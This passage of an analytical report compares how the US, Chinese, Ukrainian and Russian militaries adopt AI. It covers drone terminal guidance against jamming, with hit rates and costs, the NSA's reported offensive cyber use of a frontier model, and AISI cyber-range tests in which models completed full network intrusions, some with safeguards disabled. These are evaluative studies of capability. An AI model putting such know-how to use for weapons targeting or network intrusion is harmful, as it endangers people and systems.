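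These findings are compatible with Ding's argument. He accepts that China has deployed some technologies very widely, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail, and drones may be another. The PLA could then be quick to adopt AI built into manufactured products but slow to adopt AI that requires thousands of offices to change their procedures. Even drones require trained operators and new tactics, which manufacturing can't supply.

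### Do authoritarian states adopt faster?

People often assume that a dictatorship can adopt AI faster because its leader can order it, and this is partly true. Xi does not have to persuade a legislature to pay for a programme, and the PLA may accept accidents that would end a programme in the United States.

However, orders are much more effective at getting a military to buy a technology than at getting it to use the technology well. Hegseth's orders helped to spread chatbots through the Pentagon, but they could not make people reorganise their work. Finding out what AI is good for takes experiments, and someone has to report the ones that fail. Officers may be reluctant to report failures during a purge, especially if the project was Xi's idea.

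Scharre reports that Chinese officers are about as wary of AI as American ones, which also counts against the assumption. This fits Horowitz's theory, since any large military has habits and careers to protect. Chinese defence leaders have also publicly promised to keep weapons under human control. But the evidence is thin, because Scharre spoke to a limited number of people, and officers whom China allows to meet foreigners may be more cautious than the rest or may repeat an official line.

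The officers' caution may also matter less if Xi does not share it. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) argues that the long-standing promise in the PLA's newspaper that AI will not replace commanders may no longer hold. A leader who distrusts his generals has a reason to want machines that report directly to him. In that case the PLA might adopt AI quickly at the top, where it strengthens Xi's control, and slowly in the units below.

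Neither democracies nor authoritarian governments were consistently better at adopting earlier technologies. Tsarist Russia failed to electrify its army, while imperial Japan and the democratic United States both overtook democratic Britain in carrier warfare.

### What outsiders cannot see

The CSET studies leave out secret contracts, which probably include the most important projects. The studies also cannot show whether a supplier delivered a working system, whether a unit kept using it after the trial, or how it performed. Probasco and colleagues say they could not measure adoption.

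The United States reveals much more than China about its military's use of AI. It publishes audits and user numbers, its officials complain to reporters, and a lawsuit has exposed how one supplier's model got into military systems. As a result, observers tend to compare American problems with Chinese plans. A list of everything the Pentagon asked for in 2023 and 2024 would also look impressive, and an audit of the PLA would probably find empty posts and unfinished tasks. Better evidence of Chinese adoption would be repeat orders, maintenance contracts, courses for users, or exercises in which ordinary units rely on AI.

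Without such evidence, nobody can estimate the PLA's adoption lag in months, so nobody can say which military is adopting AI faster overall. But US labs are ahead, and US staff can now get new versions of approved models within weeks. The PLA cannot use a model that Chinese labs have not yet built, however quickly it installs new ones, so the US military should have the better model for this kind of work as long as it keeps its suppliers.

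The PLA could catch up with US forces on a new kind of use. US forces took 15 months to bring Claude into use in a major war. If Chinese labs matched that model four to eight months into that period, a PLA headquarters would have drawn level by putting the Chinese model to similar use in the remaining seven to 11 months. That seems possible given the PLA's short deadlines, but there is no public evidence that any headquarters did it. AI in drones and other weapons takes much longer to adopt, and the two militaries' adoption times could easily differ by more than the US labs' lead, so the missing information about the PLA matters most for weapons.

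## Learning in war: Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine and Russia have both put AI into weapons during their war. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has estimated that drones carry out 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Most of those drones have little or no AI, but the number with AI is growing on both sides.

The war in Ukraine is the strongest evidence that adoption matters, because armies without a frontier AI lab have changed how they fight within a few years. Since neither side has such a lab, the war can't show how much one would have helped. It is better evidence of how much adoption is worth when two enemies can get roughly the same AI.

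### How terminal guidance works

Ukraine's most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone. The pilot wears goggles that show video from the drone's camera, steers by radio and crashes the drone into the target. A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the same frequencies, so the drone's receiver cannot pick out the pilot's commands.

Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to Ukraine's government, writes in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers. These cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses the link to the drone on its final approach. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes about 11 seconds to cross 300 metres, and a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour moves 120 metres in that time. The pilot can also lose the signal without jamming,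 when the drone drops behind a hill or a building.

With terminal guidance, software on the drone flies this last stretch. Bondar watched a demonstration of a module from The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian company whose modules Steckler priced at $300. The pilot flew to the area, found a moving truck and flipped a switch to hand control to the software. One algorithm followed the truck from frame to frame while another controlled the drone's flight, and a small neural network kept correcting the truck's outline. According to Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, the company's module guides the final 400 to 500 metres, so it can lock on before the drone enters the jammer's radius. Once locked on, the drone doesn't need a signal that the jammer could block.

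The hardware is a camera and a small computer board, together about the size of a bar of soap. Bondar puts the price at $50 to $100, well below Steckler's figure. ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, needs between several weeks and a month to fit a module to a new type of drone. Engineers start from open-source computer vision software and train small models on small sets of images, because a cheap chip cannot run larger models.

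Ukrainian drone pilots still choose the target. Bondar told Nover in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that a drone could already carry one chip to recognise targets and another to fly to them. Ukrainian commanders did not let drones with both chips attack on their own because they made too many mistakes. In one case, the software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian, though nobody was killed.

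### What the hit rates show

Bondar reports that guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Joshi gave ChinaTalk similar figures, but with a much higher success rate for elite pilots. Savchii and Schönborn (2026), in *Ukraine’s Defense Tech Industry*, put the hit rate of FPV drones at 20 to 50 percent, depending on the pilot's experience. If each drone hits with probability p, an army needs 1/p drones per hit on average.

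| Source | Who is flying | Hit rate | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Most pilots, small cheap drones | 10–15% | 7–10 |
| CSIS | Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| CSIS | Pilots with guidance | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |
| ChinaTalk | Average pilots | 15–20% | 5–7 |
| ChinaTalk | Elite pilots | 70–75% | 1.3–1.4 |
| ChinaTalk | Pilots with guidance | Over 80% | Under 1.3 |
| Savchii and Schönborn | FPV pilots of varying experience | 20–50% | 2–5 |

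An average FPV drone costs about $500, so a pilot who hits 15 percent of the time spends about $3,300 per hit. With a $100 guidance module and a hit rate of 75 percent, the cost falls to $800 per hit. These calculations fit Bondar's report that units with guidance often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. A pilot who already hits half the time spends $1,000 per hit, so the module saves only a fifth, and at Steckler's price of $300 it would save nothing.

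Guidance therefore helps ordinary soldiers most. Joshi said they could learn to use it in about 30 minutes. That matters a lot to Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia and little time to train them.

These figures come from interviews rather than controlled trials, and some of the people interviewed sell the modules. It is also unclear which flights the figures include. Jamming can bring down a drone before the guidance takes over, so a success rate measured from the moment the software locks on will be higher than one measured from launch. A "hit" is loosely defined too, since a drone may reach a tank but miss the weak points where a strike would destroy it.

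Bondar's figures are not quite consistent. She writes that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. That fits a rise from 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent, but a rise from 10 percent to the same level would be at least sevenfold. If a pilot starts at 15 percent, a three- to fourfold gain would give 45 to 60 percent, which is still a large improvement.

The baseline hit rate also changes as the enemy adapts. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator Brave1, told Euromaidan Press that the percentage of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. Some of the benefit of guidance may come from restoring accuracy that pilots had lost to jamming.

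### How many drones have it

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it made that year. There seems to be no public figure for the 2026 share. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports more than 70 AI systems in use against enemy targets and more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants every frontline drone to have AI, but it does not say how many do now.

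One of the few firm numbers is for the Hornet, a drone with a range of over 200 kilometres that can detect and track targets optically. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). Ukraine made about 4 million drones of all kinds in 2025, or about a million every three months. At that rate, Hornets alone would be about 1 percent of the total.

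People close to the war give different accounts of how widely AI is used. Trench Art reports that short-range FPV drones got AI targeting on a large scale from 2025, followed by longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, said both sides had the capability but it was "not widely employed". The two accounts may refer to different degrees of autonomy, since the developer was discussing how close the two armies were to independent killer robots.

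Fibre-optic cable is a simpler way than AI to counter jamming. The drone unwinds a thin cable behind it that carries the pilot's commands, leaving no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Unlike AI guidance, the cable does not make a poor pilot more accurate. But this large Ukrainian force has dealt with jamming mainly by using cable, so AI is only part of the reason drones have remained useful.

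### The loop between units and engineers

Ukraine's drones improve quickly because their users and makers are in close contact. Much of the video that drone crews record on missions goes into Delta, the software that gives Ukrainian troops a shared digital map of the battlefield. The ministry's Avengers Labs has used this video to build a set of 5 million labelled images, which companies can use to train their models inside a protected system. Engineers then update the software, often working close to the front, and the next missions show whether the change helped.

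Developers also retrain their AI when the enemy changes its weapons. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, recognises drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type appears, Zvook's engineers need about a week to collect enough recordings to train the AI. They can then update every station remotely.

Suppliers have a reason to respond quickly because units can choose what to buy. Crews earn "e-points" they can exchange for equipment in Brave1's online market. United24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning* values one point at about $242 and reports that crews flying a drone with The Fourth Law's module earn extra points. The drone itself costs $448. This system directs more money to good products without a long procurement process, but it may also encourage crews to attack whatever earns the most points.

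Even in a war for national survival, a new kind of AI weapon can take one or two years to develop, while a software update can take days or weeks. The Fourth Law spent nearly two years developing its module. Another Ukrainian company took less than a year to get an AI-guided interceptor from prototype to combat, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). The operator selects an incoming drone with one click, and the interceptor flies towards it and recognises it on the approach.

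An advantage gained this way does not last long. Bondar found that either side can copy the other's hardware within weeks, though encrypted software takes longer. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (US Army War College, 2026), Ruzic estimates that America's adversaries adapt in cycles of six to 18 months, and that Russian engineers sometimes counter a particular signal within weeks.

If a country's AI labs were several months ahead, an army that updates its software in weeks could use that lead before the enemy caught up. Scharre doubts that a slower military could do so.

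### Russia adapts too

Russia's best-known AI weapon is the Lancet, a drone that searches for a target and then crashes into it. Open-source trackers recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024. Each Lancet costs $30,000 to $35,000, and many have hit artillery, radars or air defences worth millions. Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 percent, but that figure may be unreliable because Russia also chooses which strikes to publicise. Ruzic reports that operators send complaints directly to the manufacturer, which responds within weeks with changes such as better antennas and stronger warheads.

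Russia has also developed drones that need less contact with a pilot. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described the Tyuvik, a drone whose developers say it can strike by itself once an operator has chosen the target. Russian experts said it navigated by stored maps and image recognition instead of satellite signals.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had chosen its own target. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor and unencrypted software. They could therefore read the code the drone used to identify targets, which might help Ukraine design decoys. Ukraine's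 defence ministry says that a human operator makes the final decision in Ukrainian strikes. Russia may be able to field some weapons sooner because it accepts more mistakes, including ones that kill civilians.

In April 2025, Bondar thought Ukraine was still ahead of Russia in drone software. Ukraine also has more data. By 2024 it had collected 228 years' worth of drone video, and the drone expert David Hambling told Forces News that Russia lacks a comparable cloud system for storing such video. Despite these advantages, Ukraine was still fighting the war in the autumn of 2026.

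Fast adoption by both sides can make it harder for either to win. If only Ukraine had cheap, accurate drones, Russian vehicles would be at much greater risk near the front, and Ukrainian vehicles could advance more safely. Once both sides have them, neither can easily gather tanks and trucks for an attack. Each army destroys more of the other's equipment, but the front may barely move. The two countries' supplies of soldiers, shells and foreign aid also contribute to the stalemate.

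Still, an equal contest can be a great achievement for the smaller army. In this war, adoption has done more to prevent defeat than to bring victory. If Ukraine had adapted more slowly, it would have faced Russia's larger forces without a way to counter Russian drones or jammers.

### What both sides import

Ukrainian companies made 96.2 percent of the drones Ukraine's forces used in 2024, but they relied on imports for many of the parts. Savchii and Schönborn estimate that in early 2026 Ukrainian firms supplied 85 percent of the airframes, 25 percent of the flight electronics and 12 percent of the motors in the country's unmanned systems. They think the share for motors could reach 50 percent within a year. Bondar told Nover that chips and electronics were the only components Ukraine could not make itself. China has restricted sales of drone parts to Ukraine, which pushed Ukraine to build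 its own supply chain.

Some of the most advanced systems are American. Former Google head Eric Schmidt's company, Perennial Autonomy, makes the Hornet. The Ukrainian military uses Palantir's software to analyse intelligence and plan operations. Palantir's staff in Kyiv adapt the software to the needs of the front, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Ukraine also relies on intelligence from its allies and on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Its long-range drones may follow a route of more than 1,000 points to avoid Russian air defences, and planners sometimes use allied intelligence to draw up these routes. Ukraine could lose American intelligence again, as it briefly did in March 2025.

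Ukraine's drones run small models of its own, but the country also has good access to the American technology industry, so it is only a partial example of a country doing well without leading labs. A country without that access might adopt AI just as eagerly and achieve less.

Russia has imported technology without its suppliers' consent. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identifies 705 AI-related components in recovered Russian drones. More than half of the components, including 57 percent of the processors, came from companies headquartered in the United States, while less than 9 percent came from China. Most were ordinary commercial parts. Russia has had more trouble with communications. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that Russian forces have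 been looking for alternatives to Starlink to repeat the effects of their January 2026 attacks on Ukrainian logistics.

### Would the lessons hold at sea and in the air?

A war between the United States and China would probably be fought largely at sea and in the air, and the distances would be much greater than on the Ukrainian front. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a Hornet could cross it but most FPV drones could not. The US bases on Guam are more than 2,500 kilometres from Taiwan.

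Ukraine's uncrewed boats, which cost a few hundred thousand dollars each, have damaged or destroyed about 40 Russian vessels, according to Savchii and Schönborn. This suggests that cheap autonomous weapons can threaten ships near a hostile coast. It is much weaker evidence about a battle in the open Pacific, where the boats would need to travel further and find ships that are trying to hide.

Radio waves barely travel through water, Joshi told ChinaTalk, and acoustic modems are a clumsy substitute. Undersea drones therefore get less human help and cannot easily coordinate with each other. Horowitz agreed, but he expects "precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap and accurate weapons, to matter in every domain. He also suggested that advanced AI might help solve the communication problem. If so, undersea warfare would depend more on AI labs than FPV drone warfare does.

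Militaries have learned less from the war about AI in combat between modern air forces, because both sides keep most of their crewed aircraft away from enemy air defences. Interceptor drones account for about 20 percent of Ukraine's shoot-downs of Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia uses against its cities. Shaheds are slow and fly a fairly steady course, so shooting them down is weak evidence that a military could stop a stealth fighter or a fast missile.

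A war's length may matter more than its location. Ukraine and Russia have had more than four years to learn from each other's changes. A battle over Taiwan might last only weeks, which would give engineers time to update software but not to develop a new weapon. Both sides would start with what they had prepared in peacetime. The PLA's inexperience would therefore be a weakness, but the United States would also have less to gain from learning fast. Ukraine would be a better guide to a longer war over Taiwan.

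### Can a peacetime military learn this way?

Ruzic compares three ways of adopting military AI. The Western approach puts careful testing, accountability and legal compliance first. It produces sophisticated weapons in small numbers, and a programme typically takes five to ten years from idea to deployment. Russia puts adequate weapons into battle and improves them there, accepting failures and weaker oversight. China, in Ruzic's view, combines advanced commercial technology and large-scale manufacturing with fast decisions by the state.

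Ruzic treats Ukraine separately, as a wartime system that no peacetime military can copy whole. The threat to the country's survival makes people donate money, take personal risks and tolerate rules they would not otherwise accept. But Ruzic thinks other militaries can adopt parts of the system: engineers working inside military units, a standard route into service for promising civilian products, and government payments to companies for results in combat.

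The comparison is useful, but its evidence is uneven. Ruzic infers China's model largely from exercises, official documents and industrial policy, which don't show whether Chinese units can adapt under fire. Ruzic also puts too much weight on cost per target, comparing a $30 million Reaper that destroys 100 targets, at $300,000 each, with a $30,000 drone that destroys one. This comparison treats all targets as equal and leaves out the small drones that miss. At the hit rate Russia claims for the Lancet, each hit would cost about $39,000 to $45,000. That is still far less than $300,000, but a Reaper can also watch an area for hours and return to base. Ruzic is also too confident in predicting that the United States will lose future wars because its adversaries adapt faster, given how little anyone knows about the PLA.

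Peacetime requirements can fail in war, as happened with the X2, a drone made by the American company Skydio. Skydio designed it to US military specifications from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, so it did badly in Ukraine and damaged the company's reputation. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024, and the company's next model could resist jamming and fly without satellite navigation. The US military could have tested the X2 against strong jammers at home, but its requirements did not call for that.

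Test ranges can correct some of these mistakes. In 2024 another American company, Shield AI, flew its V-BAT drone against seven powerful jammers at a Ukrainian range. Ukrainian forces then used it to find a Russian air defence battery for a rocket strike. A range can reproduce jamming that engineers already know about, but not the way a real opponent changes its methods after seeing the drone.

Other countries can also learn from Ukraine's war without fighting in it. In July 2025 Ukraine invited foreign manufacturers to test their products in combat. Britain is paying for an AI centre in Ukraine's defence ministry, and Ukraine has offered its allies battlefield data to train their own models. In May 2026, after meeting Palantir's chief executive, Fedorov said that partners could train their AI on data from the war while Ukraine got new systems faster. American companies can therefore gain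 some wartime experience and then sell what they develop to the Pentagon.

The US military is beginning to look at these products. In July 2026 the Hornet flew in a demonstration at a Marine training exercise in California. Buying it would give the Marines a weapon that has worked against Russian defences this year. But a future enemy will have studied the drone too, and adaptation cycles last six to 18 months, so the Marines would also need engineers close at hand and contracts that let units change it quickly.

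## Cyber operations, where new models are used quickly

Cyber operations are the best current example of a lab lead quickly becoming useful to a military. By early June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using it for offensive cyber operations (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, summarising a Financial Times story). US forces had taken 15 months to start using an earlier Claude model in a war.

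Cyber operators can start using a new model quickly because they already do their whole job in software. They look for flaws in programs and use them to get into networks, and a new model can take over some of this work without new equipment in the field. By contrast, a drone has to carry its own processor, and a headquarters has to change how its staff work before a better model helps much. Cyber operators also find out quickly whether the model is right, because an attempt to get into a system either works or fails.

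The teams can be small. Curry's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (2026) reports that Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA, where they show officials how to use the model and build custom applications. In Horowitz's terms, this requires little organisational change.

General progress at the labs also carries over directly to cyber operations. Mosk explains in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) that Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Anthropic did not train the model for that task.

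### Tests on simulated networks

Britain's AISI measures AI models' offensive ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that experts build for practice attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network of about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the full attack. The network had weak defences, nobody was guarding it, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker.

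In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same range. The table combines the results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with AISI's earlier results.

| Model | Announced | Average steps completed (of 32) | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 16 | None |
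| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Best US models tested | By July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

K3 averaged about as many steps as an American model five months older. It did worse at turning known flaws into working attacks. The testers gave it 41 real flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. The best US models ran their own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 cases, while K3 never did. The testing company Irregular also tried K3 on real software. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports no verified successes, although K3 was much better than earlier open-weight models at sustaining a long attack.

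AISI has since built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The range separates the corporate, management and research parts of the network, protects the traffic between computers and runs software that detects attacks. Nobody deliberately planted a way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research part.

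AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the models did original security research, forming hypotheses about the defences and designing experiments to test them. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

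The attack could still fail sometimes despite 12 successes in 12 runs, because a model with an 80 percent success rate would have about a 7 percent chance of the same result. A bigger doubt is how closely the test resembles a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, some Windows protections were off, and no people or AI agents responded to alerts. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines.

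Zero Energy is also small and, unlike most real networks, uses no cloud services. It has no real users or old, forgotten equipment, which often make a network easier to attack. AISI did not measure how much better the models would do with larger budgets or guidance from a human expert, and an intelligence agency could provide both.

### When ability jumps between generations

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of OpenAI's best models in July, when Moonshot compared Kimi K3 with it. Less than five months later, OpenAI had two models that could reliably complete a cyber range on which GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. This improvement happened within the four to eight months by which American models have mostly led Chinese ones.

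The underlying improvement was less abrupt. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy tasks and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the hardest class.

A steady improvement can look like a sudden jump because a long attack fails if any essential step fails. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model gets one try at each. If it succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, it completes the attack only 3 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes the attack 72 percent of the time. Real models can retry some steps, so the effect is less extreme.

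AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time human experts need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its estimate the previous November had been eight months. At the faster rate, a six-month lead means handling tasks about 2.4 times as long, compared with 1.7 times at the slower rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

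Completing Zero Energy may be one of the thresholds at which a lead of a few months matters a great deal. But AISI has published results on it only for OpenAI's models, so it is unclear whether the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, could complete it.

### Selective release and Project Glasswing

Labs can keep a capability exclusive for longer by controlling who gets it. OpenAI trains its public models to refuse dangerous requests and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In August 2026 the US government told the leading labs that it would review new models for dangers such as the ability to break into classified systems. But the review exempts open models, including Chinese ones, according to *U.S. military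 wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*.

Anthropic was more restrictive. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software. The 12 launch partners, all based in the United States, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries followed in June. Anthropic's terms exclude companies under Chinese or Russian control.

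Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used these rules to estimate the effect of access to a better model. Mosk counted the software flaws that companies publicly disclosed, usually with a fix, from October 2025 to September 2026, and mainly compared the 13 firms that had access by May with 267 Chinese firms that never had it. If the two groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any extra growth among the firms with access is the effect of Mythos.

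Their disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to those of the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month from a starting point of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150 percent. The Chinese firms could use domestic models such as DeepSeek's, so the comparison measures the value of a better model rather than of having any AI at all.

The Chinese firms are also smaller, and Chinese law restricts what they can tell foreigners about flaws. But Mosk found no statistically clear divergence between the two groups before the launch, no effect when using a launch date one year before the real one, and no sign that China had tightened its disclosure rules. Limiting the Chinese group to 27 named technology firms, such as Huawei and Lenovo, reduces the estimate to about 90 percent.

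Compared with a second group of 26 large firms outside China that were not launch partners, disclosures rose by only about 40 percent, and that estimate is less certain. However, this comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June, and the effect relative to the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later.

Most of the disclosed flaws seem to be new discoveries. The median time between a firm reserving an identification number for a flaw and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. Clearing an old backlog would have made it longer. Published flaws found by the firms' own security teams rose from about four per firm each month to 32, but that explains only about a third of the total increase. Reports to the same firms from outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos, roughly tripled. Some of the rise may therefore have causes other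 than Mythos, such as improvements in public models.

Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the code of firms with access reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code than researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Part of the decline may continue an earlier trend, but Mythos seems to have led experienced researchers to shift towards the software of firms without access, including some Chinese software. Those firms thus gained a little from a model they could not use. Anyone in China who runs American software can also install the fixes.

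### The NSA's use of Mythos

Glasswing firms use Mythos to defend their software, but the NSA also wants to know how well it can attack. In August, current and former officials described critical tests of whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*. The Decoder names China and Iran as possible targets but says it is unclear whether Anthropic's engineers take part in live operations.

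This is reasonable evidence that the NSA adopted the model quickly. There is no public evidence of what it achieved, and there might be none for years even if the results were very good. The agency was still running tests in August, so it may not have been relying on the model for its most important operations.

If Mythos works as well on Chinese products as on American ones, the NSA could search a Chinese company's software for flaws with a better model than the company can use to protect it. That would be a military benefit of having the leading labs, though it would come partly from Anthropic's decision to exclude Chinese firms. The benefit depends on the flaws being hard to find without Mythos and on the target using Chinese software. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, the NSA loses a possible way into any foreign network that runs the same product and installs the update.

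### Patches, defenders and attackers

A fix protects only the people who install it. Mosk found that software makers fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, but Mosk could not observe how many users installed the fixes. Attackers also learn from publication where to look, so users who are slow to update may end up in more danger. Armed forces may be among the slowest, since they use old equipment and often have to test a change before putting it on a ship or aircraft.

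Engineers may also be repairing flaws more slowly than models find them. Anthropic said that its partners had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed. By Mosk's estimate, the firms with access were disclosing only about 470 additional flaws a month. When repairs fall behind, defenders face a long backlog, and an attacker may need only one of the flaws in it.

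So far, the additional disclosures do not seem to have led to more attacks. The share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds from 1.4 percent, mainly because the firms published so many flaws that nobody was attacking. The number of exploited flaws did not clearly change, though the data are too sparse to rule out a moderate rise or fall. Mythos helped firms remove weaknesses that an enemy might have found later, but there is no proof yet that it prevented attacks.

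Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help cyber attackers more than defenders, because defenders cannot use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes someone else's computer, but a defender's agent could shut down the network it is supposed to protect. Defenders therefore have to decide what an agent may change and who is responsible for mistakes. Organisational problems like these slow adoption elsewhere in the military, so cyber attack may have a shorter adoption lag than cyber defence.

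In early November, NCSC head Richard Horne said that the Linux project had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core software in a month. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But those attackers mostly used cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers do not need the best model to break into a badly maintained network. A lead in AI labs matters most against well-defended targets, which probably include the ones militaries care about most.

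### From access to military effect

Controlling an administrator's account, the goal in Zero Energy, is not enough to disable a radar or delay a fleet. The attacker also has to know what the network controls and whether the enemy has a backup, and has to stay hidden until the right moment, which may come months after the break-in.

Tests provide less evidence about this stage. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated network that includes industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result provided little evidence about its ability to attack machinery. A newer version later completed both of the ranges AISI had at the time. Neither range had active defenders, and a simulated plant cannot show how a damaged power grid would affect a war.

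China also got into American communications networks, water systems and power grids in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns, before any of these models existed. Skilled people with enough time can do this without frontier AI. Better models could let the same number of people attack many more networks. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

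Reliability matters more to a military than to most criminals. If Kimi K3 completes an attack one time in ten, a criminal who tries ten similar networks has about a 65 percent chance of getting into at least one. A military usually needs to get into a particular network, and a failed attempt may alert its defenders. A model that nearly always succeeds could therefore be much more useful to a military than one that sometimes does.

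### How long the advantage might last

CIA director John Ratcliffe has compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons". Anthropic's lead over other American labs was far shorter than the four-year US nuclear monopoly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI found the two models' attack abilities similar, as The Decoder reports in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The release of GPT-5.5 made the US government less dependent on one company but did not reduce the American lead over China.

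China took longer to catch up. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in July, just over three months after Mythos Preview, but it was much worse at developing attacks from known flaws. In October, K3.1 Pro was about four months behind on simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. In June, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand expected the hacking abilities of restricted models to become broadly available within the year, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*.

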